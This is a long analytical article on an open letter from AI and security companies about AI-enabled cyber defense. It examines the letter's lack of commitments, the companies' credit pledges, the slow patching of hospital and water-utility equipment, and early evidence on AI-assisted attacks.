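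The fix protected only the servers where someone installed it. Deniz upgraded more than 300 websites within 24 hours, but he already had a list of which servers ran which version and had automated the upgrades in advance. Many sites are much less prepared. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* found that only about 30 percent of the sites it studied, some 94,000, ran a current patch of PHP. The most common version was 7.4, which lost support in November 2022. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions received no official release. The PHP team published small source code changes for three of those versions, but somebody still had to build and install them.

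*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first known attempts to exploit the flaws came on October 17, four days before the fix, and that mass activity began shortly after the fix. A published patch can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what changed.

Temporary protections bought some time but did not replace a permanent fix. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, was confident enough in its blocking rules to invite the public to try to bypass them, and Deniz reports that someone succeeded. The signatories' "compensating controls" are protections of this kind, and operators of industrial equipment may have to rely on them for much longer than website owners did.

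## The objection that the letter commits nobody to anything

Within hours of publication, reporters noticed that the signatories had made no commitments themselves. This criticism is accurate about the letter but less fair to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had been offering help to defenders for months, and OpenAI announced another $1 billion in help a week after the letter. But most of this help is credit for using the companies' own models, and little of it is cash.

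### How the criticism spread

Axios cautioned that the letter contained no "commitments, deadlines or specific investments". SiliconANGLE repeated the caveat but listed the missing items as deadlines, spending pledges and "measurable targets". Axios had not mentioned targets, but the letter does not set any measurable ones.

IANS reported a few days later that the participating companies had announced no new investments. TechInformed added that the letter left unclear which signatories would provide the funding and support, or when. Turner, in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Call For Cyber Defence Push*, noticed the same gap in the request for wider access to AI models. None of the three credited Axios, and they may have found these gaps by reading the short letter themselves.

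Other coverage presented the letter as a commitment. SecurityWeek called it a "pledge" in its headline, and CPO Magazine did the same in a subheading of *“Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, told Turner that the signatories were right to "commit 'significant funding'" and that people should hold them to it.

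In the letter, the phrase "significant funding" appears in a list that begins "Here's what we think needs to happen next". By signing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed that companies like themselves ought to provide significant funding, but did not quite promise to do so. Yoon's reading still has some force, since a company that signed the letter would look foolish if it gave nothing. But the letter gives no figure, so a company could call almost any amount significant.

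### Testing the requests

If someone makes a commitment, others can ask who will act, how much they will do, by when, and how anyone would know they had done it. The table applies these questions to six of the letter's requests.

| Request | Who should act | How much | By when | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the highest-risk weaknesses | Every organization | Each decides for itself | "Immediate" priority, no date | Each checks its own results |
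| Make AI-powered defense usable for critical infrastructure | Security and technology companies | No number of operators and no price | No date | A count of organizations protected, with no target |
| Fund cyber defense, starting with essential services | Governments, none named | No sum | No date | No measure |
| Expand trusted access programs | Governments | No number of users | "Expedite", no date | No measure |
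| Provide funding for defenders | Frontier AI companies | "Significant" | No date | No measure |
| Share credible threat assessments | Frontier AI companies | No number or frequency | No date | Recipients would know, but the public might not |

The signatories are most specific about who should act, but even there they name only whole categories. Oddly, they ask governments to speed up trusted access programs, although OpenAI and Anthropic run the best-known ones and decide whom to admit. Governments do have some influence. The Trump administration blocked distribution of two Anthropic models in June, and according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*, the company has been widening access for critical infrastructure alongside US government partners. Perhaps the signatories wanted officials to clear more users faster, but they don't say so.

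The letter's most surprising omission is a timetable for the work. The signatories expect attacks to spread "in the coming months" but don't say when any of the work should be done. A reader who accepted the forecast would want to know what had to be finished by, say, the end of the year.

The letter sets no targets for its three measures of progress, which are organizations protected, speed of containment and working fixes. The measures apply only to security companies and their technology partners, not to governments or frontier AI companies, and the signatories do not say who would collect the figures.

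"Protected" is also undefined. A water utility might count as protected once it has a login to an AI model, once the model has scanned its software, or only once somebody has repaired what the scan found. These definitions could give very different totals. Containment time is easier to define, but an improvement means little unless someone records the starting point. The most useful measure is whether a fix works, because a tester can check by trying the attack again.

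The letter could easily have included some checkable commitments. A security company, for example, could have promised to help 300 water utilities by March and to publish how many of the dangerous flaws it found there had been fixed.

### What critics wanted instead

John Strand of Black Hills Information Security thought one recommendation, the request to share threat intelligence, had "some teeth". He took this to mean a more open exchange of detection methods and indicators of compromise. These indicators are traces that an intruder leaves, such as the address of a server used in an attack, and other defenders can search their own systems for them. The letter is vaguer than this, since the signatories don't say that anyone should share the information openly or free of charge.

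In CPO Magazine, Strand proposed that the companies create open initiatives to give organizations free threat intelligence feeds, and that they provide some free security services to towns and others that cannot afford them. He noted that many of the companies make billions of dollars from the security community. He also credited those that already do such work.

These proposals are much easier to check than the letter's, because the price is zero and a town can say whether it received the service. Any signatory could adopt them without waiting for its competitors. Strand didn't say how many towns a company should help or for how long. A free service that ends after a year could leave a town with a tool it cannot pay for.

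Donald McFarlane of Xcape saw a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution" in the letter. He argued that if the companies believe AI has created an urgent new risk to everyone, they should put "substantial skin in the game", including through private partnerships for collective defense, before asking taxpayers to fund another generation of security products.

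McFarlane named no sum either, but the argument about belief is good. Signing cost an organization almost nothing, so a signature is weak evidence that it takes the forecast seriously. Heavy spending on a danger is better evidence that a company believes in it. This argument bears only on the companies' sincerity, since the forecast's accuracy depends on what attackers can do, not on who pays for defense.

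"Let's stop with the open letters and actually architect some solutions," said Summer Craze Fowler, an IANS faculty member, who proposed subsidized defenses and a trained "AI Defense Corps". The corps would need a budget and people to run it, and Fowler expected government and industry to back such programs.

### The dispute over access to Daybreak

The AI news site Implicator.ai also remarked on the missing commitments and contrasted the letter with OpenAI's handling of its own trusted access program. Five researchers lost access to the program on August 19, eight days before OpenAI called for wider access. OpenAI attributed the loss to a technical issue.

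Some of those affected described losing access in a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). One had used Daybreak Blue, the tier for common defensive work, for more than a month when their access disappeared without warning. OpenAI's support staff confirmed the technical issue and told the user to apply again. The new application failed with a message that OpenAI could not verify the user's identity or that the account was ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. Another user exchanged more than 20 messages with an AI support system and never learned why they had lost access.

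OpenAI wrote on a help page that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from affected individual accounts. "This was our error," the company wrote, and it apologized. People who received an email could reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of success, and the page says that verification allows no retries or appeals.

The wording suggests that OpenAI removed the accounts as part of the correction. It may have done so because the faulty process had approved people without checking them properly, which would have given the company grounds to check them again. But OpenAI does not say so, and the users had no way to find out.

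These are a handful of complaints about individual accounts in a program with thousands of users. OpenAI may vet large customers through a separate process for organizations, so a hospital might not have the same problem. Even so, trusted access was the part of the letter that OpenAI could act on without waiting for a government or a rival. A security worker who builds a routine around Daybreak needs to know that access won't end without warning, or at least that a person will review the decision if it does.

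Applicants for financial help have no firmer assurance. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that submitting the form does not guarantee funding, model access or "a particular timeline". Such a warning is normal on an application form, but it means a utility can't plan around the offer until OpenAI accepts its application.

### Whether rivals could have promised more

The obvious reply to the critics is that more than 100 organizations, many of them competitors, could never have signed a binding text. A sum that is trivial for Microsoft could ruin a small security company, and Visa has no AI model to lend to a hospital. Only a law could bind them all, and a law is closer to what Public Citizen wanted.

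The list of signatories was also broad because signing required little. Some organizations could present what they already sold as their contribution. TechInformed gives the example of 1Password, the password manager company, which responded to the appeal by pointing to its existing integrations with AI tools.

That explains why the letter contains no common pledge, but not why the richest signatories added none of their own. They had already given money together. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google's parent company owns Google DeepMind, so the grants came from five corporate groups, all of which later signed the letter. They could have attached a similar list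 of contributions to it without requiring the other signatories to give anything.

OpenAI made three promises of its own alongside the letter, according to SecurityWeek. It would subsidize access to its Daybreak cyber models for public bodies, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure; run a program in which companies work with authorized partners to test their defenses using OpenAI's models and report weaknesses privately; and continue publishing security tools and findings. SecurityWeek mentions no sums or dates. These were OpenAI's commitments, not the signatories', so the Axios criticism of the letter still holds, but readers who saw only that criticism would not have learned that the organizer had offered anything.

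### Credits and cash before the letter

Much of the earlier help came as credits, which let a customer use a company's AI models up to a certain value without paying. A utility can use them to have a model search its software for flaws, but not to pay an engineer's salary or replace an old pump controller.

OpenAI's first offer of the year was small. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on February 5, the company launched the program that became Daybreak and committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. That April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first recipients as the specialist security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. By August, OpenAI put its credits and direct support for open-source security at $17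 million. That figure may include some of the February credits, so adding the two could count the same help twice.

Anthropic offered far more through *Project Glasswing*, which it launched in April. The program gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists the donations as $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, two open-source security initiatives, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation.

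Anthropic also published the price of Mythos Preview, which was $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. At those prices, the full $100 million in credits would pay for about 4 trillion tokens of input or 800 billion of output, enough to inspect a great deal of code. But the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which hardly needed a subsidy, and Anthropic did not say how much of the credit would go to poorer organizations.

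Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 more participants, reports that Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. That figure doesn't show how many were fixed, which is rightly the letter's concern.

Anthropic announced two more programs before the letter. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes the first, a June program for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. It offered up to $15 million in credits and weekly training, with a limit of $100,000 for smaller governments. At $100,000 each, the money would cover 150 recipients. In August, Anthropic set aside another $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their projects.

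Together, the two companies announced about $160 million in credits before August 27. The grants and donations come to at most $16.5 million, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft paid part of that. Only the $15 million program, less than a tenth of the credits, was reserved for state and local governments.

The critics were wrong if they meant that no signatory had offered defenders anything. Their objection is stronger for the hospitals and water utilities in the letter's opening lines, since most of the earlier help went to large companies, security specialists and open-source projects. Repairs to open-source software do eventually reach hospitals, but only after someone installs them.

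### OpenAI's $1 billion

On September 3, OpenAI president Greg Brockman announced a much larger sum, $1 billion, to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). The program, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, covers subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships. Groups with priority include operators of water systems and electric grids, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI is starting in the United States and aims for recipients to use the full amount within six months.

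OpenAI explicitly linked the program to the letter. Its announcement mentioned the previous week's call for collective action and repeated the letter's forecast about AI-enabled attacks word for word. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* also linked the two.

OpenAI probably planned the letter and the program together, rather than making the pledge because of the letter. It had promised subsidized access when the letter came out, and on the day of the pledge it announced more than 35 partner products and services, which would be hard to arrange in a week. If it did plan them together, OpenAI was already preparing a figure when it published the letter, which did not include one.

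Some headlines made the offer sound like cash. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that OpenAI had pledged to "spend" $1 billion, and TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* gave the same impression, although its headline also mentioned AI credits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* described the billion more precisely as "credit against OpenAI's own products". It also compared the sum with OpenAI's previous offer of up to $1 million in credits and other help to states and utilities after attacks on US water systems.

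The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* pointed out that OpenAI had not said how large a discount the billion represents, so it is unclear how generous the offer is. "Subsidized" does not have to mean free. If a utility paid half the normal price, OpenAI could count either the full value of the service or the half it gave up, and the first figure would be twice the second.

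The six-month target is ambitious as well. If each recipient used $100,000 of credit, the limit Anthropic set for smaller governments, OpenAI would need 10,000 recipients to use up $1 billion. That is five times the number of organizations and workspaces already approved for Daybreak. Training and technical support will account for part of the money, and some recipients will use much more than others, but OpenAI would still have to approve organizations far faster than before. Many would also need staff who could use the credits.

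The pledge covers most of what the letter leaves open, including who will act, how much they will provide and roughly by when. It is weakest on how to judge whether it has worked. OpenAI set no target for the number of organizations protected or flaws fixed. Help Net Security noted that the company also did not disclose the size of its first pilot, which will train public-sector and water-system defenders through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The Next Web reported that this pilot covers defenders in more than 40 states, but in OpenAI's announcement, 40 is the number of states represented at a meeting of utilities.

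The Next Web proposed judging the program by whether the 2,000 approved organizations become 20,000. That would show whether OpenAI had widened access, but an organization can have access without fixing any flaws. OpenAI's stated goal, "not just to find more vulnerabilities, but to fix them faster", is a better standard. A report on how many serious flaws the recipients had repaired would test whether the program meets that goal.

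OpenAI had made a similar promise before the pilot. In April, its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledged that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not run advanced cyber models themselves. OpenAI intended to reach them through intermediaries, such as security vendors and programs supported by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), as part of an expansion planned for "the coming days". The plan gave no sum. The pilot through the center, announced more than four months later, fits that description. OpenAI had done some work with utilities in between, but the delay shows why critics wanted dates.

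### The missing public money

Besides seeking money from companies, the signatories asked governments to pay for cyber defense, starting with services that lack staff or money. In the United States, however, federal support had been shrinking. StateScoop wrote that states and local governments were struggling to close gaps left by canceled federal funding and programs. It named the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program and the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which OpenAI later chose for its pilot.

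The signatories mentioned none of these cuts. They could have asked Washington to restore a particular grant, which would have been far more specific than asking governments everywhere to "fund cyber defense", without requiring any signatory to spend its own money. Some signatories might have lost goodwill with the administration, and perhaps fewer would have signed. AI credits can make up for only part of what the states lost, because credits with OpenAI or Anthropic can't pay for people and equipment as a federal grant can.

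## Whether hospitals and utilities can use what the letter offers

The signatories want to give AI to defenders, "starting with the teams protecting essential services". Many water utilities have no such team, and hospitals and utilities can take months to fix a known flaw in their equipment. Several practitioners who accepted the letter's warning therefore rejected its optimism. The evidence on small operators mostly supports them, but some critics overlooked that the signatories also asked for people to help with the work and for other protections where repair is impossible.

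### Why repairs take so long

John Gallagher of Viakoo told Alger that the letter's technical premise was "sound" and agreed that people can no longer fix flaws quickly enough to keep up with AI-driven threats. But he thought the letter "misses reality" by assuming that defenders have an advantage because they can find and fix weaknesses that have built up over years. He said that in operational technology and critical infrastructure, "the current pace of remediation is glacial."

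The signatories don't quite claim this advantage. They write that AI gives defenders "new ways to fix weaknesses" and that they can use the window "if we act decisively". The objection still matters because early warning helps only those who can finish repairs in time. A well-prepared website owner could install October's PHP fix within a day, but patching industrial equipment takes much longer.

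One example is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches pumps and valves. Repairing a flaw in one usually involves five steps:

1. Someone finds the flaw. It may be in the manufacturer's own code or in an open-source component inside the product. Corman (2026), in *Research-Driven Resilience*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, warned that the industry has a poor understanding of which products contain which components.
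2. The manufacturer writes a patch. The operator usually has to wait for this, because the manufacturer controls the software. Some older equipment no longer gets patches at all.
3. The operator tests the patch with the devices and applications around the controller. Gallagher called this coordination tedious.
4. The operator arranges a shutdown. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026), operators usually can't take such systems offline easily.
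5. Staff install the patch, restart the equipment and check that it works. If it doesn't restart, Gallagher said, the cost can be "enormous".

AI can speed up the first two steps and perhaps the third. Robert Eardley, chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland, said in *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos* (Becker's Hospital Review) that hospitals would need fully automated testing to keep pace. A better model doesn't speed up the last two steps, which depend on when a plant or a hospital ward can do without its equipment.

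Published figures on patching times are scarce. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, estimates that health care technology "can take over a year to patch at scale", while the more diligent makers of consumer products need days or weeks. It blames the delay on the number of connected devices, hospitals' limited IT resources and their low tolerance for downtime. The estimate supports Gallagher's description of patching in hospitals as "glacial", although it is rough and covers a whole sector. Comparable figures for water systems are hard to find, so the claim about them depends on the experience of practitioners like Gallagher, whose company sells security products for such equipment.

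ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* describes an attempt to shorten the process. Ten teams will share up to $43 million to develop tools that let hospitals secure vulnerable equipment "in days instead of months". Northeastern University's team is building digital twins, detailed software copies of a hospital's devices, so staff can see what a patch would disrupt before they install it.

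### How faster discovery can lengthen the list

At a hypothetical small water utility, one technician looks after the controllers and keeps a list of 40 known flaws. The plant can manage one partial shutdown a month, which is long enough to fix two of them. About two new flaws come to light each month, so the list stays at about 40.

The utility then gets free use of an AI model that finds ten flaws a month. The technician still fixes two, so the list grows by eight a month and reaches 88 after half a year. If AI also speeds up testing enough for the technician to fix four flaws in each shutdown, the list still grows by six a month and reaches 76 in the same period.

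A longer list of flaws doesn't necessarily make the utility less safe, because the flaws existed before anyone found them. Knowing about them helps if the technician can tell which ones matter. But an attacker with a similar model can find the same flaws and doesn't have to wait for a shutdown to exploit them. The technician also loses repair time to reading reports. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, raised this problem in a May interview with Nextgov/FCW, when companies were seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model. "When they get it, where do they start?" she asked.

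Suppose six of the 88 flaws are in equipment anyone can reach from the internet. The technician could fix those six in three months, or take the equipment off the public internet in an afternoon and repair it later. A model that identified those six flaws would be useful even if it didn't speed up any repairs.

A method for this kind of ranking already exists. In June, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to ask four questions about each flaw: whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and how much control they would gain. The answers set the deadline for fixing the flaw, which ranges from three days to the next scheduled upgrade. Clearwater, a company that advises health care organizations on security, recommends the same method to hospitals in its response to the letter, *Why Healthcare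 Can’t Wait to Rethink Patching and Incident Response*.

IANS, which published some of the sharpest criticism of the letter, called ranking flaws "a realistic first use" of free model access at organizations with few staff. But to rank flaws by exposure, an operator has to know what it has connected. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a survey of 330 professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, found that about 31 percent had no formal central inventory of points of remote access to their industrial systems.

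### Who would run the models

Summer Craze Fowler of the IANS faculty doubted that access to frontier models would help operators whose staff don't know how to use them. Because a model can respond differently to the same request, she wants fixed controls around it. A utility might, for example, let a model read a pump's settings but block it from changing them. "Who is building that at a local water company?" she asked. Her proposed AI Defense Corps would supply people who can build such controls.

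The staffing problem is well documented. Corman runs a project to protect hospitals' water supplies for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. He told Congress that a small utility's superintendent may also be its groundskeeper and IT person, and cited a finding that 57 percent of water operators expect to retire within ten years. Only about 420 of the country's 53,000 community water systems belonged to the sector's main center for sharing threat information, so most utilities would miss warnings the center sends its members.

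The best evidence on whether utilities can use free help comes from a trial sponsored by Microsoft, which signed the letter. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a two-year effort to offer up to 200 small and medium-sized utilities a free course in basics such as passwords, updates and phishing, with an optional free coach. Of the 113 utilities that expressed interest, 72 started the course and 43 finished. It should have taken about six weeks, but most participants needed much longer. The large utilities that also joined were no more likely to finish than small ones.

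In a survey of 57 participants, the most common reasons for not acting on the training were a lack of security staff (26) and a lack of money (24). The institute concluded that "free" is not enough. Its trial did not involve AI, and a model that did some of the work might require less of staff than a course does. But using a model to find flaws in a control system is harder than learning to choose a strong password. Many utilities that struggled to finish the course would probably struggle with the model too.

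Wolfgang Goerlich, also of the IANS faculty, connected these problems with the fact that no hospitals or water utilities signed the letter. Goerlich argued that model access and "subsidized tokens" would not solve understaffing and years of neglected repairs, and that success requires including the organizations at risk in the discussion. The missing signatures don't prove that nobody consulted them. OpenAI held its second meeting with utilities in the week after the letter, partly to learn from their work. The utilities at the meeting served more than half of the US population, which suggests that large utilities were well represented. But more than 97 percent of American public water systems serve fewer than 10,000 customers each, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute.

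Josh More, a third member of the IANS faculty, preferred older measures to "yet another security technology". These include retiring obsolete systems, limiting what each user can do, and dividing a network into small zones so that an intruder who gets into the billing office can't reach the pumps. The signatories also ask for much of this, including strong access controls and the replacement of old systems, so More and the signatories disagree mainly about what should come first.

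The SANS survey gives some support to More's order. About half of the reported incidents in industrial systems involved unauthorized access from outside, which better access controls could help prevent. Only 22 percent of respondents had experienced an incident, so this finding comes from roughly 70 people. But when asked what prevented them from fully securing remote access, 60 percent named a lack of time, budget or staff, and 46 percent named old systems that didn't work with the controls. More's remedies are better proven than AI, but they require some of the same staff, who are in short supply.

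### Help that comes with people

IANS wrote that the letter's recommendations imply that wider access to frontier models will by itself make critical infrastructure safer. This is unfair, because the signatories ask security companies, governments and frontier AI companies to provide hands-on support. The critics have a stronger point when they ask who will provide that support.

OpenAI accepted a week later that access to models is useful only with training and support. Its pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center will help water systems and other public bodies check and rank what the models find, then coordinate the repairs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the pilot will last six months. The program had only just begun when Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's equivalent center, told the same publication that subsidized access could bring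 essential protection to the "last mile" of health care.

OpenAI has also described an early success. After attacks on US water systems in July, it offered affected states and utilities credits and technical help. According to the company, teams used this help to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm that fixes worked, without interrupting the water supply. If they did this on pump controllers, it is a good counterexample to Gallagher's claim. But OpenAI doesn't say how many utilities took part, what they repaired or how long it took. The work it describes could have been on controllers or only on firewall settings, which are much easier to change.

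Other programs send help to utilities. Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, describes the Water Watch Center, which the National Rural Water Association and the volunteer hackers of DEF CON Franklin launched in August. The center pays security firms to watch rural utilities' networks for intruders and advise the staff, so a utility can benefit from monitoring without having its own expert.

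The White House and Texas announced another pilot, Project Watershed 250, four days after the letter. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) reports that officials had been developing it for months, so it was not a response to the letter. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead "Project Watershed 250" cybersecurity pilot* describes it as combining federal help, private technology and local utilities' experience. eSecurity Planet's *Project Watershed 250* argues that the harder question is which fixes small utilities can maintain after the outside experts leave. The pilot lasts six months, so a full answer can't come before the end of February 2027.

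Large operators are in a different position. In May, Nextgov/FCW reported that American Water, one of the country's largest water utilities, had met White House officials to discuss Mythos and the wider threat from AI. Makers of industrial equipment were asking for access to the model and were annoyed that Anthropic had initially left them out. According to Corman, the initial Project Glasswing group included no makers of industrial control systems.

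A small utility may benefit more from AI if its equipment manufacturer has it than if the utility does. The manufacturer knows the code and can write one patch for all its customers. The signatories seem to recognize this, since they ask governments to speed up trusted access "especially for critical infrastructure supply chains". This is one of their better requests, although every customer would still need to arrange a shutdown to install the patch.

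Hospitals may soon get more practical advice. MedTech Dive reports that the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit standards organization, has assembled nearly 100 health leaders to write guidance by the end of 2026 on AI-enabled attacks. A coalition representative told Digital Health Insights that the work would be "a failure" if it addressed only experts at well-funded hospitals.

### Protection that doesn't depend on a patch

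The signatories' best answer to Gallagher is their request for compensating controls, which make an unpatched flaw harder to reach or limit the damage it can cause. The same idea is in the title of Zorz (2026), *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, an article featuring hospital security advice from Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven.

The July attacks showed how much utilities can do with simple measures that require neither patches nor AI models. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) reports that workers in Braham, Minnesota, spotted a problem with the well that feeds the town's water tower, cut off the affected equipment and used a backup to get the plant running again within 90 minutes. Nobody lost water, because the tower usually holds enough for two days. In Plymouth, also in Minnesota, officials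 disconnected the compromised controllers and ran the equipment by hand. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency advised utilities to take controllers off the open internet, use strong passwords and allow only expected devices to communicate with them.

Braham had a backup, a person who noticed the problem, and time to deal with it. An attack that destroyed equipment would be harder to recover from. Corman explained that an intruder who rapidly opens and closes valves can cause a "water hammer", a pressure surge strong enough to burst a main. Most hospitals can operate for only two to four hours without water.

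His project therefore looks for engineering solutions that still work after an intruder has taken control. One is a mechanical pressure arrestor, which limits the surge before it damages the pipe. It has no network connection, so the intruder can't switch it off. One pilot community identified five such measures. They are promising because they don't depend on finding every flaw first. However, the project will reach only about a dozen of the roughly 6,000 towns with hospitals.

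The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a volunteer effort that also involves Corman, takes this approach further. Its organizers think poorly resourced operators are "unlikely to deploy AI-powered defenses" and favor simpler systems, fewer connections and practice at running without the internet. They also advise operators to disconnect whatever they can't protect, which would put many flaws out of an attacker's reach at once.

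However, utilities connected much of this equipment to save money. If they disconnect it, a lone operator who used to check a distant well from home has to drive there. According to Corman, some newer equipment doesn't work at all without an internet connection.

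## Whether the predicted attacks have arrived

In early December 2026, one hundred days after the letter, the public evidence did not show that AI-enabled attacks had become far more widespread. Attackers were using AI, and researchers were using it to find serious flaws very quickly. The autumn's biggest scare, over two flaws in PHP, did not lead to the immediate mass break-ins that many experts expected. The letter's prediction was for "the coming months", which are not over, so the signatories may still prove right.

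### What the forecast would have to mean

The signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated". The letter doesn't give the measure, starting point or deadline that a reader would need to check this.

Measuring "widespread" by the number of attacks that involve AI would make the forecast too easy to fulfil. If every criminal gang began writing its usual phishing emails with a chatbot, AI-enabled attacks would multiply even if the number of victims stayed the same. A rise in such attacks matters much more if the total number of successful attacks rises too.

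The number of serious cyber incidents already varies a lot from year to year. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). A further rise of 20 or 30 percent would therefore be unremarkable. Roughly a doubling, with evidence that AI contributed, could fairly be called "far more widespread". "Sophisticated" should mean that attackers do things that used to take rare skills, such as finding unknown flaws or guiding an intrusion through dozens of steps.

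"The coming months" suggests less than a year, so the forecast should have come true by the end of August 2027. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is part of a review that covers September 1, 2025 to August 31, 2026, so the next review should cover almost exactly the first year after the letter.

A count of the predicted attacks should exclude flaws that researchers find with AI, because finding a flaw is not an attack and may prevent one. It should also exclude the break-ins by AI developers' own test agents, because the forecast is about people who use AI against a target.

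### CrowdStrike's figures

CrowdStrike, a security company that signed the letter, had published its annual threat hunting report on August 3. The report covers the twelve months to June 30, so it provides a baseline for the forecast but can't be used to test it.

CrowdStrike's most quoted figure is for how quickly attackers use a proof of concept after it is published. Between January and June, the gap between publication and first use was under 48 hours in 88 percent of cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). SiliconANGLE gave the figure a different meaning on the day of the letter, writing that attackers had picked up 88 percent of all newly public proof-of-concept exploits within 48 hours.

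SecurityBrief UK describes CrowdStrike's 88 percent figure as a share of the exploitation the company observed, and eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* similarly describes it as a share of attacks. This is very different from a share of published demonstrations. If researchers published demonstrations for 1,000 flaws and attackers used 50 of them, 44 within two days, CrowdStrike's figure would be 88 percent, even though attackers had not used the other 950.

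Attackers who move fast are also not necessarily using AI. One of CrowdStrike's examples is React2Shell, a flaw in widely used software for building websites. The flaw and its patches became public on December 3, 2025. Working attack code appeared the next day, and two groups linked to China were attacking within 24 hours. CrowdStrike followed more than 800 leads at over 80 victims in four days. The case shows how little time defenders have to install a patch, but SiliconANGLE's account gives no sign that either group used AI.

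Another figure in the report fits the forecast less well: overall intrusions rose by roughly 4 percent, after a 27 percent rise the year before. CrowdStrike attributed the slowdown to attackers putting their time into fewer, more complex campaigns. Better defenses could also have caused it. The low figure is more credible because CrowdStrike sells protection against intrusions and has little reason to understate them.

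The real slowdown may have been sharper, because CrowdStrike changed what it counted. Earlier editions included only intrusions in which a person was typing commands inside the victim's network. The 2026 edition also includes automated attacks. Suppose CrowdStrike counted 100 hands-on intrusions one year and 104 intrusions the next, ten of them automated. The total would have risen by 4 percent, but hands-on intrusions would have fallen by 6 percent. If CrowdStrike recalculated the earlier year to include automated attacks, 4 percent is a fair measure of the growth in both kinds together.

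Although the total was nearly flat, some techniques spread quickly. Intrusions that began with a deceptive phone call occurred at twice the rate of the previous half-year, and monthly attempts at one kind of login phishing rose fifteenfold in six months. Anyone could claim the forecast had come true by picking the fastest-growing technique, which is a good reason to choose a measure beforehand.

CrowdStrike (2026) announced the report by claiming that AI was "now embedded across modern adversary operations". The announcement's two leading examples are weak support for this claim. One is the speed of the China-linked groups. The other is a North Korean group's poisoning of 131 software packages used to build AI systems, which was an attack *on* AI software. SiliconANGLE reports that the group got in by contacting an employee on LinkedIn, arranging a video call and persuading the employee to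 click a malicious link. A better example is a different North Korean group, which built fake companies with AI-generated websites and accounts to help its workers get jobs under false identities.

Two more of the company's statistics are easy to misread. In February, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their operations by 89 percent in 2025. That figure counts operations by groups known to use AI, though a group may not use it in every operation. CrowdStrike also found that AI agents set off 2.5 times as many security leads as people did. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) makes clear that these were mostly companies' own agents behaving in risky ways on employees' computers, but SiliconANGLE placed the figure in a paragraph about attackers.

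### The warning about Siemens controllers

The best official evidence available to the signatories was *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory from five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA). The agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens programmable logic controllers. The main targets included manufacturing, energy and water. SiliconANGLE dates the advisory to August 18, while NSA (2026) dates its own announcement a day later.

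The attackers search public scanning services for controllers exposed to the internet and get into some of them through default or weak passwords. They then run Python scripts, written with AI's help, that use a free programming library to communicate with the controller in its own protocol. The scripts can read and change the controller's memory, its settings and the program that controls the equipment. They also imitate legitimate monitoring tools, so a utility's staff may not notice anything odd.

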